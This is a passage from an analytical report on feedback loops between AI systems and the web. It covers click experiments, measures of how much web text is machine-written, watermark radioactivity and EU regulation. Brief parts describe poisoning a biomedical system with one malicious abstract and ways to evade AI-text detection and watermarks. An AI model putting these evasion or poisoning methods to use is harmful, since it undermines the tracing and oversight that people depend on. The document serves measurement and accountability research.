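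Agarwal and Sen report that hiding the overviews did not affect how often people searched. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 22 fewer searches per person to 12 more, on a base of 98. But the gain of 7.6 clicks per person already includes any change in the number of searches, so the conclusion that overviews reduce traffic doesn't depend on this finding.

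People in the AI Mode group clicked through to outside sites only 0.36 times per search, even though the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. But many of them dropped out or installed other extensions to escape AI Mode, so those who stayed may be unusual. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### Bounce clicks and satisfaction

In October 2025, before this experiment, Google Search head Liz Reid defended the company by saying that some of the lost visits were "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and quickly returns to the results. Search Engine Journal notes that she provided no data.

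The revised paper tests whether AI Overviews mainly removed bounces. If they did, bounces should make up a smaller share of the remaining visits. Suppose that 50 of 100 visits are bounces, and AI Overviews prevent 40 visits, all of them bounces. Only 10 of the remaining 60 visits would be bounces, so the bounce rate would fall from 50% to 17%. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reports no measurable difference in bounce rates, time on site or returns to search. That is good evidence against the strong version of Google's claim, though the study could have missed a small difference.

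At the end, participants also rated Google for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. They gave it about 4 out of 5 with or without AI Overviews, while those who stayed in the AI Mode group gave it about 3.

Radsch (2026) argues in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that this evidence should persuade the competition authorities now examining Google's AI search. The article's full headline, which says that AI Overviews "give users nothing", is too strong. More than 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or were unsure, and people are unlikely to complain about a loss they didn't notice. Most of their searches wouldn't have produced an overview anyway. The ratings also can't show whether people found correct answers, or found them a few seconds sooner. They suggest that AI Overviews made little difference to how people felt about Google, but they are weaker evidence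 that the overviews had no value.

A second randomised experiment, by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, reached similar conclusions in August 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, it tracked about 1,100 people for seven days. During the study, Google changed the code of its results page, and the extension meant to hide AI Overviews stopped recognising them. The extension hid 90% of them on the first day, none by the end, and 51% overall.

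The comparison between the groups therefore understates the effect of hiding every overview, perhaps by about half. Google may have made the change for unrelated reasons, but experiments of this kind are vulnerable because they depend on a page format that the company can change at any time.

### From lost visits to missing pages

AI Overviews draw on the websites whose visits they reduce, which suggests a return path. Publishers with fewer visitors earn less and publish less, and later AI answers then have less new material to draw on. Only the first link in this chain has strong experimental support:

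| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews reduce visits to outside websites | Measured in randomised experiments |
| Fewer visits reduce publishers' income | Inferred from how publishers earn money |
| Lower income reduces new material | Inferred |
| Less new material makes AI answers worse | Inferred |

Visits from search fell by 60% for small publishers, 47% for medium ones and 22% for large ones over two years, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by Search Engine Journal. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI Overviews, because search and people's habits also changed in other ways during that period.

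The link to income is plausible, since visits bring in advertising money and subscribers, but its strength depends on the publisher. A hobbyist's blog may lose nothing, while a site that depends on advertising could lose a lot. Payments from AI companies could replace some of the lost income, though Agarwal and Sen point out that small publishers may be unable to negotiate them.

AI features also send some visitors to websites. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside AI Overviews produced about 8% of all clicks. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports a higher estimate from a site that opted out of the features to see what would change. Clicks on the site's regular listings may have increased after it opted out. A single site's before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and it doesn't show what would happen if every publisher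 opted out.

A browser extension can't measure the later steps of the feedback loop, in which publishers respond to changes in traffic. Hiding AI Overviews from 374 people has almost no effect on any one publisher's traffic, so no publisher would hire or dismiss a writer because of it. Google could run a more informative test by withholding the overviews from everyone on a random set of topics, then counting the new pages on each topic a year later. This test would need a large number of topics.

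Even if all four links exist, the loop could dampen itself. Worse answers might lead people to click through to websites again, which would restore some of the lost visits. But people would have to notice that the answers had become worse, and participants in the experiment barely noticed when the overviews disappeared. Cheap machine-written pages could also fill the gap that publishers leave. The assistants would then still have plenty to retrieve, but less of it would come from people who had tested the products they write about.

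### Knowledge collapse

Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026), an alarming report published by TechRadar in October, describes a vicious cycle that could cause a "knowledge collapse", a narrowing of the knowledge that people can reach. The study behind it, Wright, Masud and colleagues' *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), measured the variety of claims in chatbots' answers, not whether people were producing less knowledge.

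Wright and colleagues put 200 prompts about each of 155 topics to 27 language models released between late 2022 and 2025. They used another model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, their measure of variety is

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This can be read as the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. Four equally common claims give a value of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the value is about 1.2.

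Every system produced less varied claims than the top 40 Google results on the same topics. GPT-5, the most varied, was at least 18.7% below Google, according to NDTV's *Narrower Range, Uniform Responses*. But variety had risen over time in every model family except Qwen, whereas a steady collapse would have reduced it. A feedback loop is still possible, since other improvements to the models could have outweighed its effect.

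Wright and colleagues compared the variety that Google and chatbots offer, which may differ from the variety people see. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages about a topic, and a person who opens only the first search result might see less variety than one who asks a chatbot. Wright and colleagues also found that retrieving web pages made answers more varied. That benefit depends on the web staying varied, so it could shrink if more of the retrieved pages came from similar models.

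The argument that AI reduces the production of knowledge comes from a different paper, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In its mathematical model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with an investor, who needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds, and knowledge of their own situation, such as how much risk they can tolerate.

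In the model, someone who makes an effort to learn gains knowledge of their own situation and adds a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. An AI system that gives good personal advice makes that effort less worthwhile. People save time, but they add less to the shared knowledge. The advice eventually gets worse too, because it depends on that knowledge.

In the model, general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation are complements, meaning that each is worth more in combination with the other. As general knowledge shrinks, people gain less from learning about their own situation, so they may not start learning again even after the advice gets worse.

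In the model, general knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply when AI meets their immediate needs and the AI's advice is more accurate than a certain threshold. General knowledge then eventually vanishes, even though the personal advice is good. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) says that summaries often omit these conditions. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help in the model.

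In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations are identical, never overlap, and choose their level of effort only once. Real communities include older people who can pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that adding them would change the paper's main results about stability. The assumption that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge is also debatable, because some of what AI systems publish may be new and correct.

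The click experiments don't show how much people reduce their effort. Someone who reads an AI Overview instead of three websites may have learned less, or may have learned the same thing faster. A direct test would randomly assign some people to receive AI advice, then measure what people in both groups later know and contribute to public sources.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes a related loop that runs through people's decisions. If AI advice changes what people do and write, their writing will carry its influence into later models' training data. Removing machine-written text from the data wouldn't prevent this, because the people themselves have changed. The paper notes that some studies have found less variety across people who use the same AI, but that no one has studied the complete loop.

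### When an assistant does the searching

Findings about people's clicks may not apply to an AI assistant that searches on someone's behalf. A person scanning a results page may never reach the fifth link, but an assistant can read all the retrieved passages before it answers, so a page's position might matter less to it. The page's wording might matter more, although Druck and Smith's simulations couldn't show whether models favour their own articles for their style or for their content.

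The definition of performative power still applies if the units are questions and the behaviour is what the assistant recommends. Researchers could build an assistant from a language model and a search service, then change the order of the results before the model reads them. To test the effect of wording, they could rewrite a page without changing its facts or its position in the results.

Such an experiment has an advantage over Powermeter because researchers can give fresh copies of a model the same question with the results in different orders, whereas a person can search for something for the first time only once. Researchers could then measure the change for each question separately, so opposite changes on different questions would no longer cancel out.

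Outside researchers would need to repeat each question many times, because a model's answers vary by chance. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain dishwasher in 12 of 20 answers when its page comes first in the search results, and in 6 of 20 when it comes second. The difference is 30 percentage points, but its standard error is about 15. With so few runs per question, averaging the sizes of the changes regardless of direction would also exaggerate the effect, since chance produces differences even when order has no influence.

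An AI assistant's weak preference could have large consequences if many people use the same assistant. People's different habits partly cancel out across a population, but copies of one model share the same tendencies, so a slight preference for the first result, or for a certain style of writing, would favour the same websites in millions of answers. A website owner could also test hundreds of wordings on the model in private and publish the most successful one.

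The feedback through publishers' income would also change. An assistant that fetches a page doesn't view ads or subscribe, so a site could become more influential in AI answers while earning less from its readers. Visitor numbers would then be a poor guide to its influence.

Outsiders would find it harder to experiment on a commercial assistant than on a search page. ChatGPT retrieves pages on OpenAI's servers, and the browser receives the answer only after the model has read them. A browser extension can hide or reorder the links a person sees, but it can't change which pages shaped the answer. Researchers can plant pages for the assistant to find, or they can test an assistant of their own, though those results apply to the commercial product only to the extent that the two systems work alike.

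## Estimating and tracing machine-written text

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a commercial assistant, but they can examine the text it might read. They can estimate how much of that text is machine-written, or look for evidence that a system used a particular text. These tasks need different methods, and the result of one is weak evidence about the other. Half the web could be machine-written without changing a given model's answers, and a single machine-written page can change an answer even where such pages are rare, as Ray's pizza update did.

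### Old pages and new pages

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Common Crawl is a public archive that collects a new snapshot of the web roughly once a month. The study used a detector called Open Pangram to score each page from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully machine-written), and counted pages scoring at least 0.2 as showing significant signs of AI authorship. These made up 10% of the July 2026 pages. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

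The 10% figure describes a stock, meaning all the pages online at one time, including those written long before chatbots. A flow is the pages added over a period. The machine-written share of the stock changes slowly even when the machine-written share of the flow changes fast. If 100 of 1,000 pages are machine-written and 50 new pages appear, half of them machine-written, the share of the stock rises only from 10% to about 12%. That share can also rise without any new machine-written pages, if older sites shut down.

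Even the 35% figure isn't strictly a flow, because it covers everything published over more than three and a half years that is still online. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a flow by sampling websites by when the Internet Archive first saved them. It classified roughly 35% of the new websites from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Pew Research Center points out the similarity in its notes on method, but the two figures cover different periods, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks.

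A bigger uncertainty is that only 10–15% of the pages carry a publication date in their code, and the 35% figure applies only to those. If dated pages were typical, and older pages contained no machine-written text, the overall figure of 10% would mean only about 29% of the snapshot was newer than ChatGPT (0.10/0.35). If more of the snapshot is that new, undated new pages must be machine-written less often than dated ones.

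The figure that matters for feedback depends on how an AI system uses the text. A developer who trains on a whole snapshot draws on the stock of existing text, while an assistant that answers a question about last week's news draws mostly on the flow of new text. Neither figure describes the particular pages an assistant uses.

Graphite ran the pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions through the detector GPTZero. It counted a page as AI-generated if GPTZero labelled it "AI" or "Mixed", so a mostly human-written page with some generated paragraphs could count.

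| Questions | Cited pages counted as AI-generated, January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of named things | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Other open questions | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All | 38.9% | 42.7% |

The margins of error on the bottom row are about one percentage point, but they cover only sampling error, not the detector's mistakes. The machine-written share rose more for each type of question than it did in total, which suggests that comparison questions supplied a smaller share of the pages in June (about 83%, against 89% in January). With January's mix, the June total would have been about 44%. The total also depends on the questions Graphite chose, many of which came from popular search keywords and its own marketing tools. People who ask ChatGPT fewer questions about products would probably receive fewer machine-written sources.

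Comparing these figures with the 10% for the web as a whole doesn't show whether ChatGPT prefers machine-written pages, because the two studies used different detectors and product comparisons attract a lot of marketing text. A fair test would compare the cited pages with uncited ones from the same searches. Graphite's figures also include pages written by any model, whereas the RAG collapse in Druck and Smith's simulations came from pages that the answering model had written.

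### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Every detector flags some human-written pages and misses some machine-written ones. The share it flags is therefore

observed share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

and rearranging gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages. The true share could be well above or below that:

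| False-positive rate | Detector catches 60% | Detector catches 80% | Detector catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| 5% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |

If the false-positive rate were 10%, the detector could flag the same number of pages even with no machine-written text at all. False positives affect the estimate less when machine-written text is common. If the detector catches 80% of machine-written pages and flags 35% of all pages, raising the false-positive rate from 2% to 5% lowers the estimated share of machine-written pages only from 42% to 40%.

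Pages from before 2022 are good for measuring false positives, because hardly anyone published machine-written text then. Open Pangram flagged around 1% of the pages in Pew's earliest snapshots. The same company's commercial detector flagged far fewer, so most of those flags were probably mistakes. If the false-positive rate is still 1% and the detector catches 80% of machine-written pages, the 10% figure for July 2026 becomes 11.4%. Sampling error for 10,000 pages is only about 0.6 percentage points either way, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detector.

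Pew Research Center also compared the two detectors on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96% of them. But because both detectors classify most pages as human-written, they would have agreed on about 90% of the pages even if their flags had been unrelated, going by the published measure of agreement.

AI authorship is harder to measure in small groups of pages. In the first half of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on 0.76% of .gov pages, or about five out of 669. The rate in early 2021 was 0.41%, so perhaps half of those five are false positives.

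Judging whether a single text is machine-written is even harder, because a detector's errors are easy to correct for across 10,000 pages but can't be corrected that way for one story. In October 2026, days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, the organisers put the winning story under review because a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* notes that nobody had reached a conclusive finding.

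### Two estimates from the same archive

That study estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. This is more than three times Pew's figure, though both studies used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, with snapshots about a month apart.

The larger estimate does correct for detector errors. Its researchers measured false positives on 30 snapshots from before 2022 and found a higher rate than on benchmark texts. They had chosen a threshold at which Open Pangram flagged 1% of human-written benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English only and 28.5% of those in English and another language. The company's commercial detector flagged 2 of 20,100 old pages, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The false positives clustered within sites, so page templates may have caused them.

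Correction alone can't explain the gap between the two studies. If 32.8% of pages were machine-written and the detector had a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag 10% of all pages only if it caught about 28% of the machine-written ones. It caught about 72% of machine-written texts in a benchmark from outside its training data.

Some of the gap probably comes from which pages were counted. The larger estimate covers only pages with at least 500 characters of main text after software removed menus and the like, and 58% of the captured pages qualified. If the rest contained no machine-written text, the share of all pages would fall to about 19%. Pew used the archive's plain-text version of each page, which can include menus and footers, and the two studies also set different thresholds. It's unclear how much each difference matters. Until someone runs both procedures on the same pages, "between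 a tenth and a third" is a fairer summary for English than either figure.

The published interval for the share across all languages, 22.9–24.4%, also looks too narrow. The researchers used a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but their model estimated that its detection rate and false-positive rate on web pages were nearly equal. Because the correction formula divides by the difference between these rates, Binoculars' flags provide little information about the true share. The result therefore depends mostly on one detector and its assumed detection rate. For pages without English, that rate was 36%, measured on texts by models from around 2023, and the estimated share was 17%. If the detector now catches 60% of machine-written pages without English, the same flags would imply a share of about 10%.

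A lower bound on the share of machine-written text can be calculated without knowing how much of it detectors miss. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, set their detectors to flag 1% of articles written before GPT-3.5. The detectors then flagged more than 5% of newly created English articles. If human-written articles hadn't changed in a way that triggers more false alarms, at most about 1% of the new articles were false alarms, so at least about 4% were machine-written.

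### Counting words across a whole collection

Weixin Liang and others showed in 2024 that an estimate doesn't require a verdict on any single text. They studied peer reviews at AI conferences and inferred the share of AI-modified text from shifts in word frequencies. Here is the idea with invented numbers. The word "pivotal" appears in 2% of human-written reviews and 12% of machine-written ones. If it appears in 4% of this year's reviews, then

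machine-written share = (4% − 2%) / (12% − 2%) = 20%

This method applies the same detector correction, using a single word as a very poor detector. The word is absent from 88% of the machine-written reviews, and 40% of the reviews that contain it are human-written. But across 10,000 reviews, the estimated share of machine-written reviews has a standard error of only about two percentage points. The estimate improves further when it is based on many words, by choosing the share that makes all their counts most probable.

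The 12% has to come from a sample of machine-written reviews, and the sample may not resemble what reviewers submit. In 2025, Dmitry Kobak and others avoided this problem by measuring excess vocabulary, which is how much more often a word appears than earlier years would predict. In the example, the excess is 2 percentage points. Even if every machine-written review contained "pivotal", at least 2% of the reviews would have to be machine-written to account for that excess.

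Grouping words gives a better bound. Suppose 20% of human-written reviews and 70% of machine-written ones contain at least one word from a list of a hundred. If a fifth of all reviews are machine-written, 30% of all reviews will contain a listed word. That is 10 points above the human rate, so the bound rises from 2% to 10%, which is half the true share.

Word lists go out of date. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and phrases that models tend to overuse, including "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate was 26 per 10,000 words in the first half of 2024 and still 26 two years later. Over the same period, the share of .com pages with signs of AI authorship rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes on the newer pages rose from 5 to 11 per 10,000 words. The word list alone would have shown no growth. Newer models may use these words less, or people may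 have learned to delete them. The opposite error is also possible. People who read a lot of machine-written text may adopt its vocabulary, and both methods would then count some of their writing as machine-written.

Estimating how much text is machine-written doesn't reveal the effects of that text. Dolezal and colleagues found that websites resembled one another more in months when more of them were machine-written, with a correlation of 0.47 over 33 months, but anything else that changed steadily over those months could produce such a correlation. They also compared sites directly, which is more informative, and found that machine-written and AI-assisted sites had an average similarity to one another of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for other sites. The greater similarity is a reason to worry about what future models will learn from these sites, but it doesn't show that any model has learned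 from them yet.

### Planting something that only one source contains

Investigators can show that a system used a particular text by planting a marker in it. The simplest marker is a unique string. A publisher generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one at random to put on the page, and keeps the other 999 private. If a search assistant later repeats the chosen string, the source must have been the page or a copy of it.

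Training is harder to test for, because a model may never repeat a string it was trained on. The publisher can instead compare how much probability the model gives each of the 1,000 strings. A model that wasn't trained on the page would rank the published string first only one time in 1,000. But many companies don't let outsiders see these probabilities. Developers may also remove the string before training, because random characters look like junk.

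In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) instead mixed ordinary-looking passages about an invented entity and its attributes into training data. The passages contain no odd strings for a filter to catch. The models still reproduced the invented facts after further training on general text and on example answers. Anyone who can ask the model questions can test for these facts, without access to its probabilities.

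Suppose the invented entity is a fish with eight attributes, such as its colour and the lake it lives in, and the publisher picks each attribute at random from ten options. The publisher then asks the model one multiple-choice question about each attribute. A model that never encountered the fish would get five or more right only about once in 2,300 attempts. The model has to answer without searching, since it could otherwise find the page.

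A correct answer shows who invented the fact, but not how it reached the model. Another site may have copied the page, and the developer may have collected only the copy. Publishers can narrow this down by putting different facts in different places, such as one set on their own website and another in forum posts. But this method adds falsehoods to the web. Other sites may copy them, as they did with Ray's fake update, and that would be much worse if the invention were a medicine rather than a fish.

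### Watermarks that survive training

A statistical watermark adds no false facts. In one common design, it works like this:

1. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. The split changes as the text goes on.
2. The model that writes the text slightly favours green tokens. A reader won't notice.
3. Someone with the key counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, ordinary text will contain about 50% green tokens. Getting 120 or more out of 200 by chance would happen about three times in a thousand.

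In 2024, Tom Sander and others reported that a model trained on watermarked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same green tokens, an effect they called radioactivity. Their main result, described in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), was that after fine-tuning a model on instructions and answers, they could detect watermarked text in its training data even if only 5% of the data carried the watermark. The probability of a signal that strong arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000.

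The most sensitive version of the test requires the watermarked text and the suspect model's weights. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies it to questions used to test AI models, to find out whether a model has trained on them. The tester feeds the watermarked questions into the model, records the model's most probable token at each position, and uses the key to check whether that token is green. Only the predicted tokens are scored, because the watermarked questions contain many green tokens whether or not the model has trained on them.

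A weak preference takes a lot of text to detect. If the suspect model predicts green tokens 51% of the time instead of 50%, the tester needs about 45,000 independent predictions to reach odds of 1 in 100,000. At 50.1%, the tester needs 4.5 million. The size of the preference depends on the watermarked share of the training data, the size of the model and the method of fine-tuning. In general, the more closely a model fits the watermarked text, the easier the watermark's influence is to detect.

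The 5% result doesn't carry over easily to the open web, because one publisher's pages will make up a minute fraction of a large model's training data. A big AI company that watermarked everything its chatbot wrote would be in a better position. It could also test its next model for the watermark to check directly whether the chatbot's earlier output had entered its training data.

### False alarms in watermark tests

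*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes two ways a model can fail the test without having trained on the watermarked text. One is by copying, since models often repeat phrases from the text in front of them. If the watermarked text contains a phrase with green tokens, the model may predict the same phrase later on. Testers can reduce this problem by ignoring predictions that the preceding text could have supplied.

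The other false alarm arises when the suspect model writes much like the one that produced the watermarked text. The watermark favours passages in which a likely next token happens to be green. A similar model will give the same tokens a high probability, so it will predict green tokens more than half the time even without training on the text.

Testing with a wrong key wouldn't expose this error, because only the right key influenced which passages ended up in the text. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a better comparison, running the same test on models that did not train on the marked data. Their scores show how high a model can score without that training. The comparison is reliable only if those models closely resemble the one being tested, and outsiders may have trouble finding models that are similar to a commercial model and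 known not to have trained on the marked data.

Randomised publication could also help. In a hypothetical design, a publisher writes two versions of every article, watermarks each with a different key, and puts one online at random. The tester then gives the suspect model both versions. A model that was not trained on the published versions should score equally well on both, whatever its style, so a consistent difference would be evidence of training.

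The number of tests matters too. Someone who checks 1,000 innocent models at the usual 5% level will accuse about 50 of them.

### What rewriting and filtering remove

A paraphrase will usually drop a unique string, but an accurate one must preserve a planted fact. A summary may leave out both. Rewriting weakens a watermark gradually. Each split of the vocabulary depends on the preceding tokens, so changing one word also disrupts the next few positions. Suppose the split depends on the last two tokens, and a rewriter keeps each token with 70% probability. A token and the two before it then all survive at only 34% of positions (0.7³), and a tester needs about 8.5 times as much text to detect the watermark with the same confidence.

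A filter for strange text removes random strings but is unlikely to remove a well-written passage about a fish. A developer who excludes machine-written text would also lose much of the watermarked text, but the machine-written text would then have less influence to detect.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* lists several ways to avoid detection: paraphrasing, substituting words, altering watermarks and prompting a model to write less recognisably. Each can remove the signal while leaving the content much the same. A marker's absence is therefore weak evidence that a system didn't use a text. Some influences would also leave no such markers. In subliminal learning, for example, a preference passed between models through lists of numbers.

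### Scholarly publishing, a loop that nobody has closed

Scientific papers should be among the easiest texts to trace because they have dates, named authors and lists of sources, and publishers rarely delete them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* draws on 230 publications and records, but even for these papers it found no complete feedback loop, though there is good evidence for several of the links.

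AI-written text has entered the scholarly record. Researchers have found leftover chatbot output and references to works that don't exist in published papers. When later papers repeat such a reference, the work it cites begins to look real.

AI systems also reuse the scholarly record. Dolma, an openly available collection used to train the language model OLMo, contains tens of millions of scholarly papers. OpenScholar retrieves open-access papers to answer questions about the literature. Peer reviews feed back more directly because they contain judgments. SPARK learned to evaluate research from a large collection of past reviews and now filters newly generated research ideas. Scientific Judge learned from citations which papers people prefer, and Scientific Thinker was trained on its judgments to propose new research, though the proposals were judged mostly by other language models.

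In one experiment, researchers added a single malicious abstract to a biomedical database, and it substantially changed a system's rankings of which drugs might treat which diseases. Doctors and scientists were not using that system, though.

Nobody has yet traced one AI-assisted paper or review into a known collection, shown that it changed a particular later system, and then shown that this system changed another paper, review or publishing decision. The review treats this as the main gap in the evidence. Journals contain AI text and training data includes journals, but a feedback loop between them remains only a possibility until someone fills that gap.

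The nonexistent references could help because they work like planted facts, though nobody planted them on purpose. A researcher could take one from a paper known to be AI-written, check whether Dolma contains that paper, and see whether OLMo produces the same reference when asked about the subject. A match wouldn't be conclusive, because two models could independently invent the same plausible title. Training one model with the paper and another without it would give stronger evidence.

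One paper among tens of millions will rarely change a model measurably, though, so a realistic test would need thousands of marked papers. Randomly chosen wordings, like those proposed for search assistants, would be better markers than invented references, which would do more damage than the loop researchers were trying to find.

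## What European law requires to be monitored

Two European Union laws could require some AI companies to look for feedback loops, or could allow outside researchers to look for them. The AI Act regulates AI systems largely according to what people use them for, and it explicitly mentions feedback loops. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines, and places the heaviest duties on the largest ones.

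### Feedback loops in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services, and AI in products covered by EU safety law. Paragraph 4, as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 15*, sets requirements for those that continue to learn after release. Their developers must remove or minimise the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must mitigate any feedback loops that remain. The aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group of applicants. The bias can grow if the developer retrains the system on its own output.

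The Act's sentence covers only some feedback loops, and the words "continue to learn" probably exclude more of them than any other part of the sentence. Suppose a hiring assistant searches the web for information about a candidate and finds a page that repeats its own earlier assessment. This feedback loop runs through retrieval, so on a literal reading the system isn't learning and the sentence doesn't apply. A regulator might read the sentence more broadly if the assistant also kept a memory of past cases.

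Another passage in the same paragraph requires every high-risk system, whether or not it continues to learn, to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. These could include an error on a retrieved page, whoever wrote the page.

Neither passage specifies how to measure a loop or how strong a loop may be, so the same requirements apply to a provider with a loop gain of 0.05 and one with a gain of 0.9.

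The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance after release, throughout a system's lifetime. This monitoring must, "where relevant", cover interaction with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds interaction with other devices and software.

This is the closest the AI Act comes to requiring providers to look for hidden feedback loops between systems, and it applies whether or not the system learns. But a provider has to suspect an interaction before judging whether it is relevant, so a company that has never checked where its system's output goes could decide in good faith that it has nothing to analyse.

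Neither duty applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The Omnibus did not change the wording on feedback loops, according to the copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

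### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. Articles 34 and 35 require these services to assess and reduce the systemic risks from their design and use. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors and health. Outside auditors check compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

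The DSA's list of systemic risks doesn't include feedback loops, but a loop could contribute to a listed risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the DSA's preamble treats algorithmic amplification as a source of systemic risk. They argue that this applies directly to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. Article 34 covers foreseeable as well as actual effects on elections and public debate, so a company can't wait for proof that a loop has formed before assessing the risk.

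On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Google Search and Bing had already been designated. Peers's summary *Digital Services Act* (2026), updated in mid-October, lists no designations after August.

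The European Commission has designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so ChatGPT is missing from the risk reports that other companies published in late 2026. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that those reports discuss generative AI throughout. Google, for example, added risks related to unhealthy relationships with chatbots, and AliExpress wrote that generative AI made fake reviews harder to detect. The themes Scott and Jahangir describe do not include feedback between AI systems.

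They also found that several companies had changed how they score risks, which makes it harder to compare one year with the next. This is a particular problem for feedback through training, because that feedback is slow. Some auditors also declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating.

### Have researchers received any data?

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from these services. The route to public data, in Article 40(12), has existed since 2023 (Marsh and Seiling, 2026, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). The route to internal data, in Article 40(4), opened fully only in October 2025 and requires a national regulator's approval.

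The public route has produced results. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Two months later a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to its public data for research on the Hungarian elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). But this route suits social media better than chatbots, because ChatGPT gives most of its answers to one person at a time rather than publicly.

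Internal data would be much more useful for studying feedback, but regulators had approved no applications for it by mid-September 2026, according to Bruns's notes on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). They had received 49 applications by 19 May, mostly for data from social media platforms, though some concerned AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

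Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote earlier that month that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using this route to investigate Google's AI Overviews. However, AlgorithmWatch's announcement describes only a request for data on how the overviews affect traffic to other websites. If Google supplied those data, researchers could use them to test the link between AI answers and visits to publishers' sites on a far larger scale than a browser extension allows.

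*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied on the day the portal opened and was refused almost four months later, having failed five of the seven conditions. They couldn't even prove that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator, which decides on TikTok applications. They accept much of the blame and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure that needs their university's lawyers and security staff.

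Approved researchers could in principle request very good evidence. A Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* said in November that the platforms' internal data include records of what individual users saw and the results of tests on algorithms. Companies run such tests constantly, and some may already contain the randomised comparison that outsiders have struggled to create, but access to old tests doesn't give researchers the right to order new ones. The official also acknowledged that the platforms prepare the data themselves, so researchers need to check them against other sources.

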